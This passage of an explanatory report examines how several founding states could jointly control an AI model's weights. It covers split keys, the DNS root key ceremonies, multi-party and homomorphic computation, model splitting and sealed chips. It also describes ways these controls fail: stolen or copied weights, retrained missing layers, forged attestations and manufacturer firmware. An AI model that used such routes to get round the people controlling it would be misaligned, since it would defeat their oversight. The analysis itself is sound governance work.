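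If four of the nine founders lose their shares and have no backups, the encrypted model can never be decrypted. As long as six shares survive, their holders can recreate a lost one, because it is another point on the same curve. Backups protect against larger losses, but each additional copy of a share increases the risk of theft.

Shamir's scheme also allows unequal shares. If the US held three points on the curve and the other founders one each, with six still needed, the US would have to find three partners instead of five. Control of the key would then match voting power more closely, but anyone who broke into the American office would get half the points needed to reconstruct the key.

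Key splitting is old and well understood, but many related operations still have no official standard. NIST, the American standards institute, is collecting designs. By mid-October 2026 teams had presented 60 preliminary write-ups, which include schemes for generating keys jointly, decrypting jointly and running AES, the usual cipher for files, with a shared key. NIST had not yet confirmed the deadlines for complete submissions, and public analysis will follow those deadlines.

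### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The internet's naming system, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, has depended on a shared key since 2010. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers for endings such as .com and .nl. Digital signatures let computers detect forged answers, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, manages the key through an affiliate that performs a set of functions known as IANA.

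IANA keeps the root key inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven "crypto officers", each with a smart card. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven cards to activate a device, and at least three officers must stay while the device is on. Seven other people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of them would be needed to rebuild it. No person or organisation may hold the whole key. Each of the seven must prove every year that they still have their share.

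All 21 come from outside ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, because IANA excludes anyone affiliated with either. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the current officers come from thirteen countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. The holders of the backup shares include one person from China and two from the United States. All 21 serve as individuals and don't represent their governments.

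About four times a year, at least three officers travel to one of the sites for a ceremony in which the root key signs the working keys for the next three months. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 61 numbered ceremonies up to the end of April 2026. Staff follow a published script, the public can watch a live stream, and anyone present can interrupt. IANA publishes the PIN for every smart card, 11223344, in its policy, so the cards' security depends on where they are kept and who is watching.

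In February 2020, a lock failed on one of the safes in El Segundo the day before a ceremony, and the manufacturer's remedy was to drill. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the officers, reports that the job was expected to take "a few hours" but took two days. Three officers had to extend their stay so that the ceremony could go ahead, four days late. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) puts the drilling at about 20 hours and adds that it triggered the lock's anti-burglary defences.

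Two months later the pandemic kept most of the officers at home. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options, from a normal ceremony to giving up signatures for the root zone. Without a ceremony, signature checks would have begun to fail in July. ICANN chose a ceremony with staff alone. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to surrogates on the staff in Los Angeles and took part by video. The staff signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three, in case they couldn't meet again that year.

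This was possible because the officers' smart cards stay in deposit boxes at the site, as RIPE NCC (2020) explains, and each officer goes home with only the mechanical key to a box. IANA had already drilled open the boxes of two officers who had resigned. ICANN had "expressly designed" the sites so that staff could hold a ceremony without the officers in an emergency. So ICANN's own rules and the people who would notice if it broke them, rather than the mathematics of secret sharing, prevent it from using the root key without the officers.

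Someone objected on a mailing list that using the DNS root key without the officers would damage trust. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that confidence should not depend on the officers alone, because outside auditors check the process every year and IANA publishes the recordings, software and logs. That answer is fair from an operator that wants to reassure the public, but it would be a poor one from a joint body whose members fear that it might stop obeying them. The founders would have to keep their shares on their own territory, and they would then have no emergency procedure if a war or a pandemic cut off four of them. The same tension leads Davies, in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, to ask whether physical separation around the world still makes sense or whether the system should rely more on cryptography.

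Hardware caused another problem in 2023, when the manufacturer of IANA's devices stopped making them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that the devices could not export the root key in a form that another maker's device would accept. IANA generated a successor key the same month, as planned, but a year later it generated a different one on new devices. Wessels and Arends describe the move to this later key as smooth in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the key took over on schedule on 11 October 2026, though ICANN had heard that some systems were affected. Founders who all kept their shares in one company's devices could face the same trouble, and they could not replace the key with a new one, because only the old key decrypts the weights.

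A stolen root key is also easier to recover from than stolen weights. Davies says that IANA designed its defences mainly against undetected break-ins, because it can replace the key after a detected one. Replacing keys would not help once a model's weights had been stolen. The root key also stays in its device and only produces signatures, so the officers must consent again every few months, whereas the key to a model's file is no longer needed once the file has been decrypted.

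### Unlocking once

Once the body's machines have loaded the weights, the shares give the founders no control unless something else protects the weights there, such as chips sealed against their own operators or a model that runs in parts held by different states. The file key is only 64 characters when written out, so an engineer could copy it onto a slip of paper and later use it to decrypt that version of the weights, given the encrypted file. Refreshing the shares would not prevent this, because it leaves the file key unchanged, and neither would joint decryption, because it delivers the file key. The founders could order the body to encrypt the weights again with a new key, but that would not stop anyone who had kept the old key and file.

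Running a service would weaken the founders' position further. Machines in a large data centre fail and restart, and the body would add more as demand grew. If every restart needed approval from six governments, users would often have to wait. The founders would face pressure to automate their approvals or let the body keep the file key on its own devices, and either way they would no longer decide anything. Their key shares would be most useful for models that nobody is running, such as one they have judged too dangerous to deploy.

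Even then, somebody has to make sure that the body encrypted the model and kept no other copy. Developers save copies during training so that they don't lose the whole run to a fault, and they make more to test and refine the model. The founders' shares of the key don't protect these copies. Every new version raises the same problem, and a body that kept an unencrypted copy of an old version could train it further without asking anyone.

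Inspectors could check part of this by being present when the body encrypts a model and recording its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if any of the weights change. Later they could decrypt the stored file in front of witnesses and compare its fingerprint with that of the model in service. This would expose a body that had locked away a useless file and kept the real one. It would not prove that nobody had made a copy, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. To be confident of that, inspectors would have to watch the storage and network connections at every site throughout training and see the machines wiped afterwards.

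If IANA's staff lose track of any card or device carrying a new root key between the two sites, they must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service. IANA can generate another key by holding a ceremony, but founders who followed the same rule would have to write off a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars because somebody might have copied the weights. Writing off the run would not stop any copy from working.

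## Running a model that no single party holds in full

The founders would keep more control if nobody ever put the whole model together, even to run it. Martic, Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind call this shared model governance in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018). They asked whether several parties could train and run a model so that each must consent to every pass of data through it. A founder could then stop the model at any time by refusing consent, even in the middle of a sentence, and not only before the model is unlocked.

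No official could read and approve every query, so each state would run a computer that took part automatically until the government stopped it. The state would have to keep that computer on its own territory, with its own staff. If all the computers were in the joint body's data centre, the body would have everything it needed to run the model without the states.

Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption use cryptography to let several parties govern a model jointly, but they add a great deal of computing overhead. Model splitting, which gives each party some of the network's layers, adds little overhead but protects the weights much less.

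### Multiplying numbers that nobody knows

A neural network mostly multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. In multi-party computation, several parties do this together while each holds only shares of the numbers.

Suppose a weight is 7 and an input is 4, and again only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Their product is 28, which leaves a remainder of 6. Two founders, A and B, each hold one share of each number, and the shares add up to the real value. For the weight, A holds 3 and B holds 4. For the input, A holds 9 and B holds 6, which add up to 15 and leave a remainder of 4.

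To add two hidden numbers, each founder adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder, because (3 + 4) × (9 + 6) includes A's 3 times B's 6, which neither can calculate alone. The cryptographer Donald Beaver published a solution in 1991. Before the calculation starts, a helper picks two random numbers, say 5 and 9, and multiplies them to get 45, or 1 modulo 11. The helper then splits each of the three numbers into shares for the founders.

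| | Real value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Input | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| First random number | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Second random number | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Product of the random numbers | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Each founder subtracts its share of the first random number from its share of the weight and announces the result. A announces 6 and B announces 7, which add up to 2. They do the same with the input and the second random number, and A's 7 and B's 10 add up to 6. Both founders now know that the weight is 2 more than the first random number and that the input is 6 more than the second. This tells them nothing about the weight or the input, because the random numbers could have been anything. The product they want is

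7 × 4 = (5 + 2) × (9 + 6) = 5 × 9 + 2 × 9 + 6 × 5 + 2 × 6 (mod 11)

Each founder holds a share of 5 × 9, a share of 9 and a share of 5, and both know the 2 and the 6. Each adds together its share of 5 × 9, 2 times its share of 9 and 6 times its share of 5. Only A also adds 2 × 6 = 12. A gets 4 + 2 × 2 + 6 × 8 + 12 = 68, which is 2 modulo 11, and B gets 8 + 2 × 7 + 6 × 8 = 70, which is 4. The two results add up to 6, which is 7 × 4 modulo 11, and neither founder has seen the 7 or the 4.

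Every multiplication needs new random numbers. If the founders used the same random number to hide two values, their announcements would reveal the difference between those values, as Ma, Li and Schmid point out in *FuseFSS* (2026). The helper must also keep the random numbers secret. If the helper told A that the first one was 5, A could work out the weight, because A already knows that the weight is 2 more than that number.

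Both founders have to take part here. With Shamir's shares, any six of nine founders could run the model the same way, because after the helper finishes, they only add shares or multiply them by numbers everyone knows. But a network also has to compare numbers and turn scores into probabilities, which takes many more rounds of messages.

### Multiplying encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy version, the secret key is 1,001 and each message is a single digit. To encrypt a digit, you add a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1,001. A weight of 3 might become 3 + 10 + 4 × 1,001 = 4,017, and an input of 2 might become 2 + 20 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,029. Someone with the key divides each number by 1,001, which leaves remainders of 13 and 22, and reads their last digits, 3 and 2.

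A computer without the key can multiply the encrypted numbers to get 28,235,493. Dividing this by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 286, whose last digit is 6, which is 3 × 2.

But the random multiples of 10, known as noise, grow too. The remainders 13 and 22 have become 286. If the computer multiplies by the encrypted 2 again, the hidden value becomes 286 × 22 = 6,292, which is larger than the key. Dividing by the key then leaves a remainder of 286, so the key-holder reads 6 instead of 2, the last digit of the correct answer, 12. Real systems regularly reduce the noise in a step called bootstrapping, which takes a lot of computation. They also pack tens of thousands of numbers into each encrypted object, so that one operation works on all of them.

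A joint body could run an encrypted model on its own machines while the founders held shares of the decryption key. Each answer would come out encrypted, and six founders would have to help decrypt it. They would also need proof that what they were decrypting was an answer, because the body could otherwise send them an encrypted piece of the weights and they would decrypt it without noticing.

Most existing systems encrypt the user's question but leave the weights readable, because this takes less computing. In the toy example, multiplying the encrypted 3 by an ordinary 2 raises the remainder from 13 to only 26, rather than 286. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) confirms that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computing than multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language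 Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats encrypting the weights as an established alternative that affects speed. Only encrypting the weights would help the founders, since a body that can read them doesn't need anyone's key.

### What it costs to run a language model

In 2018, Martic and colleagues reported that each multiplication under homomorphic encryption took more than 1,000 times as much computing and more than 1,000 times as much space. Multi-party computation took more than 24 times as much computing and needed more than 16 bytes of messages to multiply two 16-bit numbers. They concluded that neither method could train a large network.

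Both methods can now run language models, but only small ones. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the data must pass through the whole network for each token. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. The largest conventional model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a size researchers reached in 2024 and have not passed since. Kimi K3 is more than 200 times as large.

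The table gives the audit's figures for four leading systems. The last column is a projection to a model with 405 billion weights.

| System | Method | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion weights | Data exchanged per token | Projected time per token, 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Multi-party computation, two parties and a helper | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | 6 minutes |
| PUMA | Multi-party computation, three parties | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 2.6 hours |
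| BumbleBee | Both methods combined, two parties | 14 minutes | 5.6 GB | 13 hours |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption, one server | 52 seconds in batches of 32, about 28 minutes alone | Not given | 44 minutes in batches, 23 hours alone |

An ordinary computer without such protection produces a token from a 70-billion-weight model in a few hundredths of a second. At PUMA's projected speed, a 100-token answer from the largest model would take 11 days. SIGMA would need about 11 hours, not counting the helper's work. For each token, the helper would first have to send the parties about 4.9 terabytes of random data that they could use only once.

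These figures are hard to compare. Das and colleagues found that researchers had tested only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems under matching conditions. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives PUMA's time as about five minutes per token because Das and colleagues left out the time spent reading the question.

Ma and colleagues have since made SIGMA's approach 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast, in a system that treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise. Homomorphic encryption has improved more. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) produced a token from the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3 in under 100 seconds. In September, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip to read a 128-token question with the same model. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this in 94.5 seconds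 on one H100 and in 21.6 seconds on eight chips of another type. These three systems show that encrypted computation is getting faster, but they don't do what the founders need because they leave the weights readable.

Multi-party computation would probably be even slower for nine governments than the table's figures. The weights would have to be secret from everyone, and Das and colleagues note that multiplying by weights takes more work when the parties hold them as shares. SIGMA and PUMA also ran on fast local networks. With a 70-billion-weight model, the systems that exchange data would send 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

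Adding parties also slows the model down. In *Federated Inference* (2026), the delay on very small networks rose from under a second with two parties to several seconds with five, excluding the time messages take to travel. Nine parties is not too many in principle, since *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes tests with 11 to 63.

Most of these systems also assume better behaviour than the founders can count on. Of the 62 in the audit, 55 protect against parties who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, and only four against parties who break them. A government that has just seized a data centre may well send false numbers. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) reports that guarding against this makes a 7-billion-weight model about 3.5 times slower, even with a protected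 hardware module. Secrecy also depends on the parties not pooling their shares. That is acceptable when six of nine founders have to pool them, because six founders have the right to unlock the model anyway. It is more dangerous in a system with a helper, because the helper and a single founder could together read the weights.

The founders might accept this overhead for a small model they seldom use. For anything larger, they would look for a method with less overhead, such as model splitting or sealed hardware, which adds less than 7 per cent according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

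### Giving each state some of the layers

In model splitting, founder A might hold the first layers of a network and founder B the rest, with neither seeing the other's weights. To answer a question, A runs it through the first layers and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to B, which finishes the calculation. In training, B also measures the error, adjusts its own weights and tells A how the activations should change to reduce the error, so A can adjust its weights too.

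The founders could train the model from the start without any single party holding all of it, so a complete copy would never have to exist, unlike with a divided key.

But layers protect a model less well than shares of a key do, because B's layers contain much of what the model has learned. B could replace A's layers with random numbers and retrain the network. Martic and colleagues call this the model completion problem. They ask how much training an attacker would need to recover the original performance, assuming the attacker has all the training data and every weight except the missing ones.

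They measure the answer as a fraction of the original training cost:

hardness(α) = the lowest expected value, over all retraining methods, of (cost of retraining to level α) ÷ (cost of original training to level α)

Level 1 is the original model's best performance, and level 0 is an untrained model's performance. If training cut the error rate from 100 to 40 per cent, level 0.9 would be an error rate of 46 per cent. If the original training took 100,000 steps to reach a given level and retraining takes 40,000 to reach the same level, the hardness is 0.4. Hardness can't exceed 1, because the attacker can always train a new model from scratch.

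Martic and colleagues trained five networks, erased one part at a time and retrained them. AlexNet and ResNet50 recognise objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection. A3C and Rainbow learned to play Atari games, and IMPALA learned 28 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional game world. The table shows the median hardness for the easiest and hardest parts to replace, using the faster of the retraining methods in each case.

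| Network | Hardness at full performance | Hardness at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.39–0.44 | 0.06–0.18 |
| ResNet50 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.02–0.09 |
| A3C | 0.11–0.66 | 0.06–0.42 |
| Rainbow, without its stored experience | 0.70–0.71 | 0.49–0.58 |
| Rainbow, with its stored experience | 0.39–0.52 | 0.25–0.34 |
| IMPALA | 0.39–0.51 | 0.28–0.62 |

The game-playing networks were generally harder to repair. They learn from their own attempts, and a network that has lost a layer plays badly, so it collects little useful experience. Rainbow keeps a record of its last million moves. Repair took much less retraining when the attacker had that record from before the erasure, and a joint body would probably have kept such records.

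The number of missing weights had little effect on how much training it took to replace them. Replacing A3C's first layer, which holds 0.6 per cent of its weights, took 66 per cent of the original training, while replacing the largest layer, which holds 93 per cent, took 33 per cent. A state that asked for the largest part of the network might therefore get a weak veto.

An attacker willing to accept a slightly worse model would often need much less training. ResNet50 reached level 0.9 with between 2 and 15 per cent of the original training. Like today's language models, it has skip connections, which are shortcuts around its layers. Martic and colleagues think that these spread what the network has learned across many layers, which makes any one layer easier to replace.

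Martic and colleagues warn that all their figures are upper bounds on how hard it is to replace a missing part, and that much faster retraining methods probably exist. The appendix gives some support for this. Every part of ResNet50 took about 35 per cent of the original training to replace, whether it held ten thousand weights or six million. The experimenters had planned 60,000 rounds of retraining and reduced the size of the adjustments after 20,000, a third of the way through. Such a reduction often produces a sudden improvement. The 35 per cent may therefore reflect the schedule more than the network, and an earlier reduction might have given a lower figure.

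An attacker inside a joint project would have another advantage. The states on either side of a missing state have seen what went into its layers and what came out for every query they handled, and they could train replacement layers directly on these pairs. Das and colleagues report recent severe attacks on splitting schemes that don't use cryptography. Some recovered hidden weights, and others recovered users' inputs.

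Even a hardness of 0.4 would not stop everyone. Replacing a missing layer of a model that cost $500 million to train would cost $200 million, which would deter a criminal gang but not the US government. The experiments removed only one layer or block at a time, though, and replacing a state's entire part of the model might cost more.

Model splitting also works badly with a voting rule. If nine founders each hold a different ninth of the layers, each has a veto. To let any six run the model, they would have to cut it into 126 pieces and give each founder copies of 56, as with the padlocks. Any five founders would then be missing only one piece out of 126, a much smaller gap to fill by retraining.

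### Pieces that stop fitting together

A thief who can't take all the pieces of a split model at once might collect them one by one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes to defend against this by repeatedly changing the pieces, so that those from different times don't fit together. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, which wants volunteers to train large models together over the internet and share the income. Each volunteer would hold one stage, a group of neighbouring layers, but somebody might leave and rejoin under new names until they had held every stage.

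Suppose that stage A multiplies its input by 6 and stage B multiplies the result by 5, so that together they multiply by 30.

1. A picks a random number, say 2, and sends it to B.
2. A multiplies its weight by 2 and gets 12, while B divides its weight by 2 and gets 2.5. Together they still multiply by 30.
3. Both delete the 2.
4. Half a minute later they do the same with another random number, say 4. A's weight becomes 48 and B's becomes 0.625, and together they still multiply by 30.

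A thief who took A's weight after the first change and B's after the second would have 12 and 0.625, which multiply to 7.5. To repair the model, the thief would need to know the factor of 4 used in the second change.

In a real network, the activations between two stages are long lists of numbers, and the stages use a random invertible matrix, a table of numbers whose effect another table can exactly undo. If *V* is the last set of weights in stage A, *U* is the first set in stage B, and *T* is the random matrix, then

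*V* × *U* = (*V* × *T*) × (*T*<sup>−1</sup> × *U*)

Stage A stores *V* × *T* and stage B stores *T*<sup>−1</sup> × *U*. In the language model Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, *T* has 2,048 rows and columns, so nobody could guess it. Long and colleagues mostly use matrices that rotate the numbers without stretching them, to keep rounding errors small.

Skip connections make a missing layer easier to replace, but they also make theft harder. They carry activations past a stage, so each stage has to fit the stages on both sides of it, and a thief needs every stage from within three consecutive changes. New volunteers wait for two changes before they receive a stage, so nobody can leave and return quickly enough to learn the matrices in between.

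The changes have little effect on performance. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of them to Llama 3.2 1B and a smaller model, and the predictions stayed practically the same. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed answers by about 3 per cent and used about 10 per cent more memory. Training three versions of the older model GPT-2 with the changes took 1.6 per cent longer.

They also tested whether a thief could repair mismatched pieces by training. They assembled a copy of Llama 3.2 1B with layers from different times, and at first it predicted text no better than an untrained model. Training it to a perplexity of 20, about the uncertainty of a choice between 20 equally likely tokens, took at least 60 per cent as much text as training a new model to that level. This is a modest target for a small model, and a thief would probably want a better one.

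The scheme assumes that the attacker has far less computing power than the network as a whole. Long and colleagues estimate the chance that a thief collects a matching set as roughly

(*T* − 2) × (3*pR*)<sup>*S*</sup>

where *T* is now the number of changes, *p* the thief's share of the computers, *R* the number of copies of each stage and *S* the number of stages. With a million changes, ten copies of each of 20 stages and 0.1 per cent of the computers, the chance is about 3 in 10<sup>25</sup>. A thief with half of the computers would almost certainly have a full set within the first three changes. (The formula holds only for small shares, but the exact version gives this result.)

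A joint body may have far more access and money than a small thief. If it ran all the stages in its own data centres, it would always have a complete matching set. If the founders ran the stages, the body could still afford to retrain. Long and colleagues consider even a tenth of the original training cost too much for the attackers they have in mind, but Forethought's body would exist to carry out the largest training runs in the world.

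The joint body might also be able to calculate the missing matrices. Long and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who saw the activations for the same input at two times could work out the combined effect of the changes in between. They consider this impractical for a volunteer and easy to prevent. But a joint body would handle all users' questions, so it could easily send the same one twice. It would then need only the activations from the states concerned.

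The founders could still use the scheme against spies, much as they would refresh the shares of a key. A foreign agency that stole one state's layers this year and another's next year would have pieces that didn't match. But Long and colleagues have tried the scheme only in simulations on single machines, and they admit it would make the weights harder to inspect. To check a model for dangerous tendencies, the founders would first have to agree to put it together.

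### Eight states in a chain

Distance would slow a split model far more than the random matrices do. Suppose eight states each host an eighth of a model's layers, and a message takes 40 milliseconds to get from one state to the next. Suppose also that the calculation takes 20 milliseconds per token in total, or 2.5 in each state.

The last state has to send each new token back to the first, because the model needs it to calculate the next one. Each token therefore crosses eight links, which takes 320 milliseconds, and the calculation takes another 20. At 340 milliseconds per token, the model generates about three tokens per second. In one building, where messages take almost no time, it would generate 50.

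| | One building | Eight states |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token | 20 ms | 340 ms |
| Answer of 500 tokens | 10 seconds | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| Answer of 10,000 tokens | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 57 minutes |
| Answers in progress when every state is busy | 8 | 136 |
| Total output when every state is busy | 400 tokens per second | 400 tokens per second |

The speed for one user is close to what people have achieved in practice. Long and colleagues cite Petals, a volunteer network that has run a 70-billion-weight model over the internet at up to six tokens per second.

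Total output need not fall. Each state spends 2.5 milliseconds on a token and can work on other answers while that token travels. If 136 answers are in progress, every state is always busy, and a finished token leaves the chain every 2.5 milliseconds, just as it would in one building. The states would need more memory to store the intermediate results for 17 times as many unfinished answers.

The traffic would use very little of the capacity of the connections between the states. If the activations for one token are 8,192 two-byte numbers, each state sends the next about 16 kilobytes per token, compared with the 2.1 gigabytes that PUMA's three parties exchange. At 400 tokens per second, each state would send less than seven megabytes per second.

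The delay would slow training less, but training would need much more bandwidth. Each training step sends a large batch of text through the chain and corrections back, which adds 14 journeys of 40 milliseconds each, or about half a second. But if the batch contains four million tokens, each state must send its neighbour about 65 gigabytes. This takes about five seconds at 100 gigabits per second, and sending the corrections back takes about another five.

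A chain would therefore suit work made up of many separate tasks, such as translating documents or answering questions from the public. It would be a poor way to run an AI agent that has to reason for hours, because each step depends on the one before. A task that takes such an agent a day in one building would take more than two weeks in the chain if the agent spent all its time writing tokens. A joint body competing with private companies would have a strong reason to ask the founders to let it put all the layers in one place.

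The chain also stops whenever any state's computers stop. If each site works 99.9 per cent of the time and failures are independent, a single site is down for about nine hours a year, but the chain of eight is down for about 70. The states could reduce this by storing copies of each other's layers. But if each state also held the next state's layers, four states, every second one in the chain, could run the whole model without the other four.

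## Unlocking weights only inside sealed hardware

A chain of eight states is slow because its layers are in different countries. Sealed hardware, technically called a trusted execution environment, uses chips that keep data hidden from their own operators. With it, the founders could keep all the layers in one building and still hide them from the people who run it. Cloud companies rent out such chips to customers who don't want the company to read their data. The founders would be like those customers, since the joint body would run the chips without being able to read the layers.

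### From start-up to erasure

The founders would first agree on the software that may run the model. This software would load the encrypted weights and answer questions, but have no function for exporting the weights. Each founder would read the code and calculate its fingerprint.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a commercial version with one owner, who releases the key to a model only after a check of the machine's hardware and software. With nine founders and a threshold of six, it might work like this:

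1. The body asks to unlock a model, and each founder sends the machine a random number.
2. As the machine starts, its chips calculate the fingerprint of the software they are loading.
3. Inside the seal, the machine creates a new private key and a matching public key. It then signs an attestation, a statement containing the fingerprint, the founders' random numbers and the new public key. The signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer fused into the chip, which no software can read.
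4. Each founder checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the approved software. Its own random number shows that the attestation is new and not a recording.
5. Each founder that agrees encrypts its contribution with the machine's new public key and sends it. Only the sealed machine can read it.
6. Once the machine has six contributions, it recovers the file key and decrypts the weights inside the seal.
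7. When the session ends, the machine erases the keys and the weights. To start again, it needs six new contributions.

If the founders sent the machine their key shares, it would hold their whole private key, and anyone who broke into it could open every version of the model. Sending the results of a joint decryption, as with ordinary stored weights, would be safer because a break-in would expose the file key to only one version.

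An AI server contains ordinary processors, usually from Intel or AMD, as well as AI chips, and the founders have to check both. NVIDIA offers an online service that does this, but founders who relied on it would have to trust NVIDIA's results, so they would do better to run the checks on their own computers.

### Permission that lapses

Unlike with a divided key alone, the file key never leaves the sealed machine, and the operators see neither the key nor the weights.

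The founders could also make their permission temporary. NVIDIA describes the attestation check as typically a "one-time startup event", so a machine that passed it could run for months. But the approved software could require new permission every day and erase the weights if fewer than six founders gave it. A founder could then help stop a running model by withholding permission. The software would need a clock that the operators couldn't turn back. Licences built into the chips would apply the same idea to any software, not only the approved program.

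Temporary permission would also make restarts easier, because a computer in each capital could automatically approve any machine running the agreed software. Automatic approval defeats the purpose of an ordinary divided key, but here the computers would still reject any machine whose software had changed, and a government could withdraw its consent by switching off its computer.

The seal doesn't fix flaws in the approved software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of sealed hardware, notes that the hardware protects the environment but not the program running inside it. If the program has a flaw that lets a user extract the weights, the machine will pass every check while leaking them. The seal also doesn't protect against copies made before the model was encrypted. To prevent those, the body would have to train the model in sealed hardware too.

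### The chip maker as a tenth key-holder

Anyone with a valid signing key could forge an attestation for an ordinary computer. Six honest founders would then send their contributions to that computer, which would give its operators the weights. The chip maker could do this without breaking into any founder's office, because it puts the secrets into the chips and vouches for them. It would be an extra, unelected key-holder, more powerful than any founder because it could obtain six contributions by deception.

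NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies, so the US government could pressure any of them. If it had also seized the American data centres, it would probably have the encrypted file.

The chip maker can also change how the hardware behaves through updates. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that many devices run firmware, their most basic software, only if the manufacturer has signed it. A manufacturer could sign a version that leaks data. The founders could refuse to unlock weights for firmware they hadn't examined, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found NVIDIA's system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. If NVIDIA issued an urgent security fix, the founders would have to choose between trusting new code they hadn't read and keeping old code with a known flaw.

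Petrie and Aarne propose a separate security processor that accepts an update only if enough named parties have approved it. Updates should need at least as many approvals as unlocking the weights does. If unlocking took six founders but an update took only three, those three could approve an update that lowers the unlocking threshold to three. An update could also change the rules for approving later updates.

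Another weakness is that an attestation shows what software a machine is running but not necessarily which machine is at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting a customer's data to a compromised server after the customer had checked a genuine one. The founders would therefore want a register of the individual chips their inspectors had seen installed, and would send nothing to any other chip.

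### What sealed chips could run in late 2026

NVIDIA has a mode that protects eight H100 or H200 chips together. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the sealed mode of AI chips did not yet support work across several of them, but this claim, which cited an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues, was already out of date. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, had spent a year measuring multi-chip systems of that generation with its partners by the time they published *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* in June 2026.

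In the H100 and H200 mode, data travels unencrypted between the AI chips, which matters if the operators can reach the connections. The next generation, Blackwell (including the B200 and B300), encrypts this traffic. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, slightly less than the 1.56-terabyte download of Kimi K3, though newer chips have more memory.

NVIDIA's latest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts all the connections between them, and NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. One rack would have enough chips for a copy of Kimi K3, for which Moonshot recommends at least 64. Some of the software may not support the rack yet. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers one of its packages for running sealed programs, lists servers with several H100s, H200s or B200s but not the rack.

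The seal hardly slows the calculations themselves. Most of the slowdown comes from sending protected data and commands between chips, so its size depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 per cent when running models on B200s with well-configured software, but 30 to 40 per cent with some standard settings. NVIDIA's own tests on B300s show losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) found 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports 13 to 27 per cent on Blackwell chips. Verma and Drean found that, with unadapted software, the wait between tokens could more than double when the machine had few users.

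Training on eight chips took 10 to 13 per cent longer in most of Asad and Grunseid's tests. Verma and Drean lost 18 to 32 per cent of their training speed when adapting existing models. If a $500 million training run took 13 per cent longer, it might cost another $65 million, but the slowdown is tiny compared with that of multi-party computation.

These figures don't directly apply to a frontier training run. A run on 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, or about 1,400 of the new racks. Asad and Grunseid explain that sealed Blackwell chips can't send data directly to chips in another server. The data has to pass through the ordinary processors in both servers, along a path that carries only about 10 gigabytes per second for each AI chip. They didn't measure how much this would slow training across servers.

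A new standard should restore direct transfers once chips and software support it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is adding trusted connections to other devices. Until then, a joint body could run a very large model in sealed hardware but would probably have to train it outside. The founders would still need inspectors to look for copies of the weights.

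### Attacks by whoever runs the building

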